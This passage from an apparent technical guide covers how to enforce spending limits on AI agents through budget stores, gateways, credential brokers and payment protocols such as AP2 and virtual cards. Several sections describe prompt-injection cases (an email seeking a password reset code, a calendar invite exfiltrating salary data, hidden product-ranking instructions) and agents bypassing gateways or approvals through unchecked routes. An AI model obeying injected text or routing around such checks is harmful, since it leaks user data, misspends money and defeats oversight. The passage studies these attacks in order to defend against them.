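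To create a budget for agent A, the support agent in effect pays $400 from its own balance. The store reserves the $400, marks it as spent and ties it to the exact receipt that agent A will hold. The support agent then has $600 left. If something goes wrong before the store registers agent A's receipt, the $400 stays marked as spent until somebody has investigated, for the same reason that an uncertain refund stays charged.

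The draft requires implementations to pass a test in which at least three sub-agents ask for budgets at the same time. Each amount is acceptable alone, but together they exceed the parent's balance. If three sub-agents each asked for $400 out of $1,000, the store could grant at most two requests.

If the shop divides the money, agent A may run out while agent B still has $250 it doesn't need. The shop could instead let all three agents draw on the same $1,000, as long as they reserve each refund in the shared store.

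Both arrangements require a single store. If two stores accept the same receipt, each can pay out the full amount, and comparing their records at the end of the day is too late to prevent this. The draft therefore forbids a business with separate stores from claiming a single overall limit. The business must either restrict the receipt to one service or describe the limit as applying to each service separately.

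The draft also counts a refund as spent slightly earlier than the sequence above does. The store moves the money from "reserved" to "consumed" just before the software contacts the payment company, so a lost response requires no change to the balance. At the same moment, the store checks that nobody has revoked the permission since the reservation. Each reservation has a deadline for reaching the payment company. If the deadline passes and the store has no record that the software began the payment, the store can release the money. The refund's identifier stays on file, so nobody can reuse the old request.

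The draft has little formal standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Version 06, dated 9 September 2026, is Schrock's individual submission. No group within the organisation has adopted it, and it expires on 13 March 2027. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the system.

The evidence that the design works also comes from Schrock's own team. Its prototype has passed tests for overspending, repeated requests and sub-agents that compete for the same balance. The tests also include a deliberate failure, in which two separate stores accept the same budget. But the prototype lacks several features that the draft requires, including the late check for revoked permissions. Schrock reports no independent implementation and no use with real transactions.

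### When an attacker uses up the budget

A limit that works perfectly can still harm the shop's honest customers, because money that goes to an attacker can't go to them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a similar case with computer-checked proofs.

In Dongol's example, an agent may send only one message and is supposed to answer an email with the user's calendar. The email contains an instruction to send the user's password reset code as well. If the agent obeys before it sends the planned reply, the attacker receives the code and the monitor refuses the legitimate reply because the allowance is used up. If the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email, the injected message fails for the same reason. Dongol therefore recommends using up budgets before any untrusted text arrives.

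Dongol's budget counts messages, and the paper is about leaked data, so the budget applies to refunds only by analogy. An attacker who talked the shop's agent into five improper $200 refunds on different orders before 10:00 would use up the $1,000 daily limit. The limit would cap the loss as intended, but any other customer seeking a refund before midnight would have to wait for a supervisor.

A refund agent can't follow Dongol's advice, because the customer's message starts the work. In a more useful example from Dongol, a user approves a reply, but the approval allows the agent to send any one message. An injected message can use up that approval, and the user's own reply then never goes out. If the approval covers the exact message, an injected call can succeed only by sending the reply the user wanted. A supervisor who approves the $450 refund should likewise approve a particular order,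 amount and card, so that no other refund can use the approval.

The shop can also cap each customer's share of the daily budget, although an attacker with several accounts could get round that. Or it could reserve part of the $1,000 for refunds that a supervisor has approved, so some money would remain after an attack on the agent.

An attacker may not even need a successful refund, because a reservation takes up budget whether or not a payment follows. If reservations never expired, someone could block the agent for the rest of the day by starting requests and never finishing them, which is a reason Schrock gives for the deadline on reservations. But a deadline can't free the budget held for a refund that may already have reached the payment company. If the company stops responding at noon, these uncertain refunds could fill the shop's budget by the afternoon even though no money has left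 its account, and the agent would have to stop until somebody reconciled them.

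## How does direct access bypass a check on tool calls?

The checks and spending totals described so far work only on refunds that pass through them. If the shop's agent can reach the money by another route, such as a payment key saved on its machine, the $200 and $1,000 limits don't apply. Complete mediation forbids such routes, but the shop has to find and close them itself. Agents often come with general tools for running commands and browsing the web, which make these routes harder to find and close.

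### The condition a check has to meet

Let R be all the routes by which the agent can cause money, or something worth money, to leave the shop. Let C be the routes on which the check runs. The check can be a reference monitor for the shop's money only if every route in R is also in C:

```
R ⊆ C
```

A check on tool calls can't cap an agent's refunds if the agent has even one way to send money without going through it. If the refund tool stops at $200 but the agent can also run a script on the same machine that sends any amount, the agent's real limit is whatever the payment company will accept from the script. A better check on the refund tool wouldn't lower that limit. Testing the check wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the test calls all go through it.

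To use a route, the agent needs a connection to the system that controls the money and some authority that the system accepts, such as a key, a login or a database account. The shop can close the route by removing either one. If the agent needs both for its ordinary work, the shop has to limit what that authority allows instead.

A model may take an unchecked route just because it is available. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports tests with two agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent and carry out its tool calls. When a runtime's own tools for commands, files and the web stayed on alongside an external gateway, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. The paper gives no count, so the tests don't show how often this happens.

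### An inventory for the refund agent

The shop's inventory should list every way to pay out its money. An inventory of only the agent's tools would leave out keys, logins and databases.

| Route | Does the refund tool's check run? | What refuses an improper payment |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool | Yes | The check on the order, amount, destination and totals |
| A payment key on the agent's machine | No | The payment company, once the shop has cancelled that key and keeps the new one elsewhere |
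| A logged-in payment dashboard | No | The dashboard, if the agent's account can't make refunds |
| Write access to the store-credit balances | No | The database, if the agent's account can only read |
| A sub-agent with its own connection | No | The payment company, if the sub-agent has no key of its own |
| A store-credit tool | Only if the rule covers store credit | A rule that covers every way of giving a customer something of value |

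Deleting the saved key may not be enough, because someone may have copied it. The shop therefore has to cancel it.

A dashboard login works as a credential, though people may not think of it as one. An agent that can operate a browser can use a staff member's open session, and replacing the payment key doesn't end that session. The shop can keep staff logins off the agent's machine and give the agent an account that can only view payments. Zhou and Zhang also describe ceLLMate, a system that intercepts a browser's requests and links them to the actions they carry out, such as a purchase.

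With write access to the balances, the agent could add $450 to a customer's store credit without making a payment, and the customer would spend it later at the checkout. If the same database held the day's refund total, the agent could also lower that figure, and the refund tool would then approve refunds it should refuse. Blocking the connection won't work if the agent needs the database to look up orders. The agent's account should be able to read the database, but only the refund procedure should be able to change balances and totals.

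A sub-agent with its own connection can pay without calling its parent's refund tool. The rule that authority may only get narrower doesn't help if the sub-agent's key didn't come from its parent.

Some routes around the check run through another program. The shop's nightly script refunds cancelled orders, so an agent that can cancel an order can cause a refund without requesting one. The script therefore has to send its refunds through the same check. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives a similar example of a bank's customer-service agent that can update payee details as well as start transfers. Changing a payee moves no money, but it can redirect a later transfer. The shop's inventory should therefore include any tool that can change where a refund goes.

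### How aiAuthZ closes other routes

Kodathala built aiAuthZ, a gateway that decides whether to allow each tool call. It runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a deceived agent can't edit the policy there.

The gateway also determines whose authority applies. Each user's software signs every message with that user's secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use number, and the time. By default, the gateway rejects a message whose time is more than 300 seconds off. Each tool call must then identify the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the rules for that message's sender. If a customer writes that a supervisor has approved $450, the message still carries the customer's signature, so the gateway applies the customer's rules.

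The policy can restrict who may use a tool, how often, and with which recipients, web addresses and file paths. Kodathala doesn't describe a limit on amounts of money, so the shop would have to add its $200 ceiling.

None of this affects a tool that doesn't use the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies, listed from weakest to strongest.

The weakest safeguard is a configuration check, in which a program scans the settings of common agent runtimes and reports a failure if the gateway is present but the runtime's own command, file or web tools are still on. The check finds a mistake but doesn't stop anyone from repeating it, so Kodathala recommends running it automatically whenever the software changes. It looks only for overlapping tools, so the shop would still have to search separately for a saved payment key.

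A stronger remedy is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host machine's files. A built-in web tool could still try to contact the payment company, but the connection would fail. This setup also blocks access to the dashboard, as long as the gateway doesn't forward dashboard traffic. It doesn't protect a balance database on the same internal network.

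The strongest remedy is a credential broker, which keeps the secrets on the gateway. The agent's request contains only a placeholder, such as the name of the payment key. If the policy permits the call, the gateway inserts the real key and forwards the request. A tool that bypasses the gateway has no key to use, even if it can reach the payment company.

By default, the aiAuthZ gateway only returns a decision and leaves the runtime to make the call. The runtime then needs its own access to the payment company, and nothing stops it from making a call the gateway has refused. The broker therefore requires aiAuthZ's optional forwarding component. With it, the gateway sends the request itself, so the runtime doesn't need the key.

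Even then, the broker protects only systems that require a secret the agent lacks. An open dashboard session already contains its credential, and some internal databases accept any connection from the local network. A shop would therefore want the locked network, the broker and a read-only database account.

### What the aiAuthZ tests measured

Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each at different settings for randomness. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous tool call even once. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model tested, refused half.

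The gateway blocked every dangerous call. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows from the setup, because the policy denied those tools to the person making the request. The result still shows that a business could change models without changing what the gateway permits.

Another test rebuilt nine cases from a study in which researchers attacked working agents. The full system blocked all nine, while a version without verified senders blocked four. In the other five, an attacker posed as the owner and used a tool the owner was allowed to use, so rules that checked only the tool call's arguments couldn't distinguish the attacker from the owner. This supports verifying the sender, though the test compared versions of Kodathala's own code, not finished products from different developers.

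On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but even without the gateway, no attack succeeded against either of the two models tested. The gateway also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models. Each condition had only 20 pairs of task and attack. Kodathala notes that any check with the same list of recipients would have blocked the same calls.

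The gateway made each decision in at most 0.03 milliseconds. This excludes the network trip that a gateway on a separate machine adds to each call.

All these experiments sent the dangerous calls through the gateway. Of the three remedies, only the configuration check has a reported result from a live system. It passed a locked-down installation of the OpenClaw runtime and failed one whose built-in tools were still on. Kodathala reports no trial in which an agent tried to leave the locked network or pay without the brokered key, so the case for these stronger remedies rests on their design. That case is good, since a payment company should reject a request without a valid key, but the design doesn't guarantee that a particular shop has removed every old key.

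### Who keeps the inventory complete?

Tong and colleagues state that AID-Guard's protection holds only if a business declares every credential, network address, process and connection that could produce the effect it wants to control. Each of these routes must also pass through AID-Guard's adapter or an equivalent check built into the tool.

A maintainer owns the list and must update a version number whenever a credential, address, process or route out of the network changes. AID-Guard checks the number again before submitting a request and rejects the request if the number has changed since the approval, so an earlier approval can't start a payment under the new arrangements. A request it has already submitted may still go through.

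The prototype can verify that the system matches the registered list, but it doesn't discover routes missing from the list. Tong and colleagues treat automatic discovery as a separate problem. In their experiments, the agent had no access to the unprotected route used for comparison, because access would have broken the condition. AID-Guard's success against a fully compromised agent is therefore not evidence that it would protect a shop that has left a working key on the agent's machine.

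Even a careful inventory can become incomplete later. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. This can happen without anyone deploying new code, because a tool server can change what it offers. They recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool, changes a tool's format or lets the agent delegate to another agent.

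Unregistered agents are harder to track. An employee might build one with a key that other programs share, so its refunds would look like they came from those programs. Surapani and colleagues suggest recording each agent's tools, the data that can influence it, the sub-agents it can create and the person responsible for it. They also warn that burdensome registration drives people to build agents without telling anyone. Getting a credential through the approved process therefore has to be easier than borrowing a colleague's key.

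The shop can look for unlisted routes by comparing the payment company's list of refunds with the gateway's log. A refund missing from the gateway's log probably came by such a route. The money has gone by then, but the shop can close the route before the next refund. Store credit would need a similar comparison, because it never appears in the payment company's records.

### Where should the check sit?

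Surapani and colleagues compare six places for a check. A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but calls can avoid it more easily. A check close to the money or data is harder to avoid but usually has less information about why the agent is acting. Three of the six show the difference most clearly:

| Position | Information available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | A sub-agent's call may take another path |
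| In the orchestrator, the software that plans the work and assigns it to sub-agents | The task, earlier steps and, if recorded, the source of each value | It covers only actions within that software |
| At the service that carries out the action | The credential, the action and the resource | It often can't tell for whom the agent is acting |

The other three are a wrapper around a tool, a gateway in front of a service, and a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network connections an agent can use. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting system files, but it can't check whether the user authorised a particular transfer.

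In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction for the assistant to send the user's salary information to an outside address.

A guard beside the model can block the proposed email, but it can't trace the request to the invitation unless other software supplies that information. If a sub-agent sends the email by another path, the guard doesn't run. A wrapper around the email tool can reject emails to outside addresses, but it would also reject one the user wanted. Similarly, the gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so without a record of the delegation it must either refuse all such emails or let this one through.

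An orchestrator that records the source of each piece of text can refuse to send the email because the request came from an untrusted invitation. If the email bypasses the orchestrator, only a check at the service can guarantee a refusal. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several checks. Their example is reasoned, not experimental, so it doesn't measure how much each check would add.

A check at the service works better for refunds than for emails, because most refund rules depend on records rather than the conversation. The shop can therefore put the main check in its own refund service and give the payment key only to that service. A check in the orchestrator would still help with questions that the records don't settle, such as whether the request came from the customer or from text hidden in an attachment.

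Even a check that agents can't bypass can be too coarse. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a platform for building agents, every call passes through Amazon's permission system, which Surapani and colleagues count as a strength. But the system bases its decisions on the action and the resource, without identifying the person the agent is acting for. It also has no built-in rule for a call's arguments, such as the amount of a refund.

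### Approval for effects instead of tool names

Calls to the store-credit tool may pass through the gateway and still avoid the refund limit. If the policy requires a supervisor's approval only for calls to the refund tool above $200, the agent can give the customer $450 in store credit without approval. In the simulated shop described earlier, a limit on the refund tool would not have stopped the improper $129.99 credit or the $1,899 replacement sofa.

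Tallam calls this approval evasion. In Tallam's example, a company requires approval before an agent sends an email outside the company. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends that person an invitation containing the meeting's details. Tallam would attach the approval requirement to the permission to transmit information outside the company. Sending the email and inviting the outsider both need that permission, so both would wait for a person's approval.

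The shop could similarly define a permission to give a customer something of value. Refunds, store credit, gift cards, discounts and free replacements would all require it. The $200 limit would apply to their total for each order, so a $150 refund followed by $150 in credit would need a supervisor's approval.

The shop would have to decide how to add these up. A replacement may cost the shop much less than the customer paid, and some store credit is never spent. The shop could count everything at full price, which is simple but sends more cases to supervisors, or set a separate value for each kind.

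Somebody also has to work out which effects each tool can have. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which describe the resources a tool may use, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make to other systems. The check may allow something the policy forbids if a contract leaves out an effect, or block legitimate work if the contract lists effects the tool can't produce. A contract can also go out of date while the tool's name and arguments stay the same, for example if a discount tool also starts issuing credit for past orders.

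Zhou and Zhang express the aim as a condition similar to the one for routes:

```
effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the policy permits
```

The shop has to describe both sides in the same terms to compare them. A program can check the condition automatically if the policy and contracts use a sufficiently simple formal language and the contracts include every possible effect. The condition also depends on confining the agent so that it can't act outside the controls, because even a perfect set of contracts would not cover a payment key on the agent's machine.

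Tallam also uses an action's effects to decide when approval should come. An executed bank transfer can't be quietly reversed, so the bank's agent would need approval before each one. A system might instead correct a calendar change afterwards. A refund is more like the transfer, since the shop may not be able to recover the money once the customer has it.

Tallam argues for this design from its structure but doesn't formally prove that it works. Tests of a prototype covered only the core program that evaluates policy, and Tallam leaves testing the whole system with a working agent to future research. The argument about approval is still persuasive because it depends on a visible gap in rules that name tools, though how often agents would exploit that gap is unknown.

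### The costs of a single gateway

A gateway that holds every secret is a single valuable target for attackers. Kodathala accepts that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's host defeats the design. Tong and colleagues say the same about AID-Guard's gateway and the database that records its permissions.

Going without a gateway may be worse, though, because every machine that runs an agent may then hold a payment key, and each of those machines acts on text from strangers. A single machine running a short, fixed program is easier to defend. The shop can also limit the damage if the refund gateway is breached by giving it only the refund key and keeping payroll and supplier credentials elsewhere.

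Dividing authority within the system also helps. In AID-Guard, someone who steals only the key that signs capabilities can't make a payment with it, because the server must also hold a matching record.

An attacker who takes over the gateway may also be able to hide the takeover. aiAuthZ links its log entries with hashes, so a change to one entry breaks the chain, but someone with full access could rewrite the whole log. The shop could detect this only if it had stored a recent hash somewhere else. The gateway also holds the secret keys that users sign with, so whoever controls it could forge a user's message. As Kodathala acknowledges, the log can therefore serve as evidence for the shop, but not for an outsider who doesn't trust the shop.

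Under default-deny, the agent's refunds stop if the gateway fails. A second gateway would help only if it shared the first one's record of spending and of messages already used. Kodathala warns that gateways with separate records can accept the same message twice. With a shared record, all refunds would still stop if that record failed.

The agent must not have access to any manual route that staff use during an outage. Giving the agent an emergency key would make refunds faster during the outage, but it would also restore the direct access that the gateway was meant to remove.

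A buyer's agent is harder to confine because it has to visit merchants' websites. A gateway that forwarded its web traffic would also have to recognise a purchase on each site. The principal can keep the card number away from the model, but an attacker who controls the gateway could still use the card, up to any limit the issuer enforces.

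## How do payment protocols, cards and wallets carry the limits?

A gateway protects the money only while its owner controls the gateway. A limit enforced by a bank, card network or payment company still holds if an attacker takes over every machine that runs the agent, because the company refuses the payment on its own systems. But as with any check made near the point of payment, the company usually can't tell whether the principal wanted the purchase.

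Payment companies designed most of these limits for purchases. Suppose a consumer lets an agent spend up to $200 on a pair of shoes.

### Virtual cards

A virtual card is a card number that an issuer can create for a single agent, supplier or purchase. When the agent pays with it, the merchant's processor sends a card authorisation request through the card network to the issuer. The request includes the amount, currency, merchant and a merchant category code, which identifies the merchant's line of business. The issuer checks these details against the card's rules and approves or declines the payment.

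For the shoes, the consumer could ask for a card that works once, at shoe shops, for up to $200, until Friday. The issuer would decline a request for $250 whatever led the agent to make it, and a thief who copied the number would face the same limits. The issuer sees every request on a card, so it can also keep one running total for several agents that share the card.

The category code describes the merchant, not the goods, so a card meant for printer paper can also buy headphones. The final charge can also exceed the amount the issuer approved, for example when a restaurant adds a tip. If the consumer freezes the card, the issuer declines the next request, but a payment it has already approved may still go through. A one-time card for the exact price, which Stripe has used for agents, reduces these problems.

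### Tokens for an agent or a purchase

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay supply agents with tokens that hide the card number and carry the consumer's purchase limits. The network matches the token to the real card, and the issuer still decides whether to approve the payment. The consumer can cancel an agent's token and keep the card.

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, the buyer's application sends the payment details to a payment company with an allowance that states the maximum amount, the currency, the merchant, the checkout session and an expiry time. The payment company returns a token, which the application passes to the merchant. If the maximum is $200, the merchant can charge $199 but not $250, and no other merchant can use the token. Stripe's version, the Shared Payment Token, also restricts the seller, the amount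 and the time, and the application can revoke it before the merchant uses it.

Ten $200 tokens would still allow $2,000 of purchases, so either the company that creates the tokens has to track the total, or the consumer has to rely on the underlying card's limit.

### AP2's roles and mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) describes the purchase in more detail, using mandates that several companies can check. Google released version 0.1 in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, is continuing the work.

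AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every model and agent as a potential attacker. The checks must therefore run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a model to talk to other agents.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, assembles the purchase and carries it out.
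- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are approving and obtains their consent. No model may run it.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the agent's authority to pay and releases a payment credential.
- The merchant supplies the checkout, which lists the goods and the price, and checks that the agent may buy them.
- The merchant payment processor checks that the credential covers this particular checkout and processes the payment.

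One company may play several or all of the roles. If it supplied the agent, the screen and the wallet, it would be checking its own work on the buyer's side.

There are two kinds of mandate, each with an open and a closed form:

| | Open form | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate, for the merchant | Which items and merchants are acceptable | One specific checkout, signed by the merchant |
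| Payment mandate, for the credential provider, network and processor | Conditions such as a price range, permitted payees and a budget | One exact amount, payee and payment method |

When the user is present, they see the finished checkout and approve both closed mandates themselves. If the user will be absent, they approve open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. A merchant that can't tell whether a purchase meets the conditions can ask for the user to come back and approve it.

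AP2 can run within a wider shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP activates AP2's mandates only if both the business and the shopping platform declare support for them, so a UCP purchase may not have AP2's protection.

### One purchase under an open mandate

AP2 gives an example in which an agent buys a pair of limited-edition trainers for $199. The user's conditions are one pair of that model, from one merchant, for no more than $200, within an hour. The purchase goes as follows:

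1. The shopping agent drafts an open checkout mandate with the item and merchant, and an open payment mandate with the price limit and payee. The payment mandate also contains a hash of the checkout mandate, so nobody can use it for a different task.
2. The trusted surface displays both. The user confirms their identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates. Each names the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use them. The user can now leave.
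3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout for $199.
4. The agent creates the two closed mandates, puts the checkout's hash in both, and signs them.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It verifies the signatures, confirms that $199 is within the range and that the payee is on the list, and returns a payment token.
6. The merchant receives the token and both checkout mandates. It confirms that the hash matches its latest checkout and that the item and merchant meet the conditions, then starts the payment.
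7. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts from the merchant and the processor.

The credential provider would have refused to issue a token if the price had risen to $210, and the merchant should have refused the checkout if the agent had chosen other shoes for $199. As with macaroons, a verifier must also refuse a mandate with a condition it doesn't recognise.

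The merchant enforces the condition on the item but also profits from the sale, and a dishonest one could skip the check. The credential provider is more independent, but it can't check the item because the payment mandate it receives contains the price and payee and only a hash of the checkout. The price limit can therefore stop a payment beforehand, but the item condition may only help in a later dispute, when someone could use the mandates and receipts together to show that the goods didn't match what the user had approved.

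The payee condition can also be broader than it looks. If it names a marketplace, any seller there may supply the goods.

### Totals, units and cancellation in AP2

The $200 limit in the example applies to each purchase separately. If the agent closed the same open mandates twice, with two checkouts for $199, each payment would meet the conditions and the total would be $398.

AP2 forbids the shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt. The documentation suggests enforcing this with ordinary code in front of the agent's signing key. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, so the mandatory part of the rule applies only to the shopping agent, which AP2 expects an attacker to manipulate.

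For repeated purchases, a payment mandate can include a frequency, a maximum number of uses and a budget. The verifier has to add up earlier payments and refuse any new payment that would exceed the budget. When payments arrive together, the verifier needs to reserve each amount atomically so that their total stays within the budget, but the specification doesn't describe this step. A mandate might also permit cards from two credential providers, and each would then need to know what the other had approved.

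AP2's documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the price range in whole cents, and the trainers' limit appears correctly as 20000. But its short example of a price range has a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number, and its example of a budget has 1000.00, apparently in dollars. If one company's software wrote 20000 to mean $200 and another's read it as dollars, the limit would become $20,000. Companies that use AP2 should test that their software interprets amounts the same way before moving money.

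Cancelling a mandate is also difficult. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, but it does not specify how users could manage them through a separate trusted surface. A user who no longer trusts the agent might have to wait for the mandate to expire or ask the wallet to block the card. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish, but an agent waiting weeks for a price to fall needs a mandate that lasts for weeks.

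### Reused mandates in version 0.1

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026), examined what happens when software presents a valid mandate more than once. An agent might do so by accident after a lost reply, or an attacker might copy the mandate from a log. The paper found that AP2 didn't require verifiers to accept each mandate only once, or to check that it was being used for the intended task and merchant. Checking the signature and expiry date doesn't catch either problem, because both remain valid.

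Their remedy is a verifier that every request passes through before it reaches the merchant or payment company. It makes two checks beyond the signature and expiry:

- It computes a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, and compares it with the hash in the signed mandate. A mandate for one merchant then fails at another.
- It records the mandate's nonce in the same step as it checks whether anyone has used it. A second request with that nonce fails.

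In simulations with a mock merchant, Lan and colleagues found that a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks, while their own verifier stopped them all without refusing legitimate requests. The nonce alone stopped a mandate from being reused in the same setting but not in a different one, and the hash alone did the reverse. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.7 to 3.8 milliseconds, including about 2.5 milliseconds to check the signature.

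The perfect scores follow from comparing a verifier that has these checks with one that lacks them. The timings are more informative. They come from a simulation, but they suggest that the extra checks would add only about a millisecond. The mandate's issuer also has to include the hash and nonce in the signed mandate, because the verifier needs them there.

If a reply is lost and the agent's software retries with the same single-use nonce, it gets a refusal and still has to find out whether the payment succeeded. An idempotency key would instead return the original result.

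Version 0.2 ties each closed mandate to its open mandate and to one merchant's checkout, which largely prevents a mandate from being used in the wrong place. Reuse remains a concern because this version has a weaker rule on overlapping mandates.

### Manipulation before the signature

None of this helps if the agent chooses the wrong product. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system on version 0.1 with four agents, all running Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When one product's description contained hidden instructions to favour it, the shopping agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six trials, the choice plainly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. Without the instructions, the system returned suitable products.

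In a second test, someone posing as another customer tried to get that customer's stored data. The system disclosed it in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt to do so in three more. A mandate's signature does not prevent this, because the agent retrieves the data before anyone signs anything. The credential provider has to take the customer's identity from the login instead of the conversation.

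Ten trials with one older model can't establish how often such attacks would succeed today. Debi and colleagues also measured the ranking, not completed purchases. The user in their system still had to approve the cart and might have noticed the wrong shoes. If the user were absent, the conditions in the open mandates would have to block the purchase.

AP2's documentation acknowledges that injected text may lead an agent to a poor choice, but argues that the mandate's conditions limit the damage. This is largely right for the trainers purchase. An attacker who fully controlled the agent could not make any single payment above $200 or pay another merchant, as long as the verifiers checked the conditions correctly. But the argument assumes that the mandate contains the conditions the user wanted.

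### Why a valid signature does not prove intent

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on version 0.2. In the main demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. According to the merchant's product information, the purchase needs a limit of up to $80 and the payee will become clear at checkout. A sub-agent is supposed to report any difference between the user's request and the draft mandate, but a recent change to its prompt lets it accept differences that seem justified. The agent therefore drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on the payee.

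The trusted surface displays the higher ceiling as headroom for a $50 purchase. The user sees no warning and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera, and every check succeeds without any forgery because $80 is within the signed range.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, rather than the model, compare the draft with the user's $50 limit and reject any draft that exceeds it, whatever the merchant's explanation. The trusted surface would display the exact maximum, state if the mandate allowed any payee, and refuse to sign if the user hadn't agreed to that. This applies default-deny to the drafting of a permission. It works well when the user gives a number, but a request to keep the price reasonable gives the code no figure to check against.

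The camera is one of five demonstrations. In another, a lookalike service causes the agent to fall back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer protections against reuse. A third exploits fraud-risk data that the agent supplies, so a stolen card avoids an extra identity check. The last two involve shared infrastructure. In one, a credential provider fails to keep different merchants' records separate, and in the other, a tool server can't identify which role is calling it. The proposed fixes are mostly conventional, such as requiring an exact protocol version and accepting risk data only from an authorised signer.

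The five demonstrations cover all eight high-risk threats in the paper's list of 48. A threat counts as high-risk if it scores at least 7.0 out of 10 in at least one of five system designs, with no defences in place. Reuse of a mandate was just below the threshold, scoring 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 for several agents acting at once.

One person assigned the original scores. Eight others then rated samples of the threats, and their ratings gave the same severity level in 111 of 120 cases. A separate threat-modelling tool identified 32 of the 48 listed threats, in full or in part, and no others. The list therefore has support beyond one team's speculation, although the tool worked from that team's description of AP2.

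Aviv and colleagues attacked a system they had built themselves because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed at the time. The attacks show that a careless implementation can fail in these ways, but not how many companies would make the same mistakes or whether a card network's fraud checks would stop the resulting payments.

### Wallets with session keys and allowances

A program on the blockchain can enforce the limit for cryptocurrency. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw agents that control a wallet's private key directly or have delegated authority to sign. An agent with that key can spend everything in the wallet, while delegated authority can be much narrower.

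The simplest form is a token allowance. Many digital currencies, including stablecoins that track the dollar, run as programs that record each owner's balance. The owner can authorise another address to spend up to a set amount, and the program subtracts each payment from what remains:

```
Owner approves the agent for 200    remaining: 200
Agent pays a merchant 150           remaining: 50
Agent tries to pay 60               refused
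```

The blockchain processes these payments one after another, so two agents can't both spend the last 50. Reducing an allowance is less safe. If the owner lowers it from 200 to 100, the agent could spend the original 200 before the change takes effect and then the new 100, for a total of 300. The usual precaution is to set the allowance to zero, check what the agent has spent, and only then grant a new amount.

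An allowance limits the total but not who receives the money. A smart-contract wallet can limit both, because it runs a program that checks each payment. The owner keeps the main key and registers a session key for the agent. The wallet accepts the session key only under set conditions, such as payments of up to $50 a day to two merchants until Friday. Revoking the session key takes effect once the blockchain has processed the change, and a payment processed before then usually can't be reversed.

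The wallet's rules have to cover every action that can lose money. If the session key could also grant allowances, an attacker could use it to get around the daily limit by authorising a third party to spend from the wallet. A mistake in the wallet's program could have the same effect.

Under x402, a protocol that Coinbase started, a website can answer an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. This exchange doesn't cap what the agent spends, so the wallet has to. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, also offers sessions in which the buyer sets money aside in escrow and then signs vouchers against it, so a session with $20 in escrow can cost at most $20. Mao and colleagues judged this protocol the most operationally mature of those they reviewed in early 2026.

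The 2025 draft of ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents, defines registries for agents' identity, reputation and validation, and leaves payments out of scope. Their survey credits the standard with spending limits and revocation, which doesn't fit that draft. A registry can help a buyer decide which agent to deal with, but it doesn't cap what that agent spends. The place to look for a cap is the wallet's own program.

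### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who refuses the payment | Main limits | Running total | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual card | The issuer | Amount, merchant category, expiry | Yes, if the issuer sets one for the card | At the next card authorisation |
| Visa or Mastercard agent token | The network or issuer | The consumer's purchase limits | Depends on the issuer and scheme | When the network or issuer disables the token |
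| OpenAI and Stripe payment token | The payment company | Amount, merchant, checkout, expiry | No total across tokens | Before the merchant uses the token, if the payment company supports it |
| AP2 open mandate | The credential provider, merchant and processor | Items, merchants, price, dates, budget | Only with a budget condition | Mainly by expiry |
| Token allowance | The currency's program | Total amount | Yes | When the blockchain processes the change |
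| Session key | The wallet's program | Amount, recipients, period, expiry | Yes, if the program records it | When the blockchain processes the change |

AP2 can carry the most detailed limits on a purchase, but it depends on several companies checking their parts correctly. Virtual cards have less detailed limits, but merchants already accept them and the issuer alone decides whether to approve a charge. A consumer could combine the two by putting a virtual card with a $200 total limit behind an AP2 mandate, so that a second $199 purchase would fail at the issuer even if every AP2 verifier missed it.

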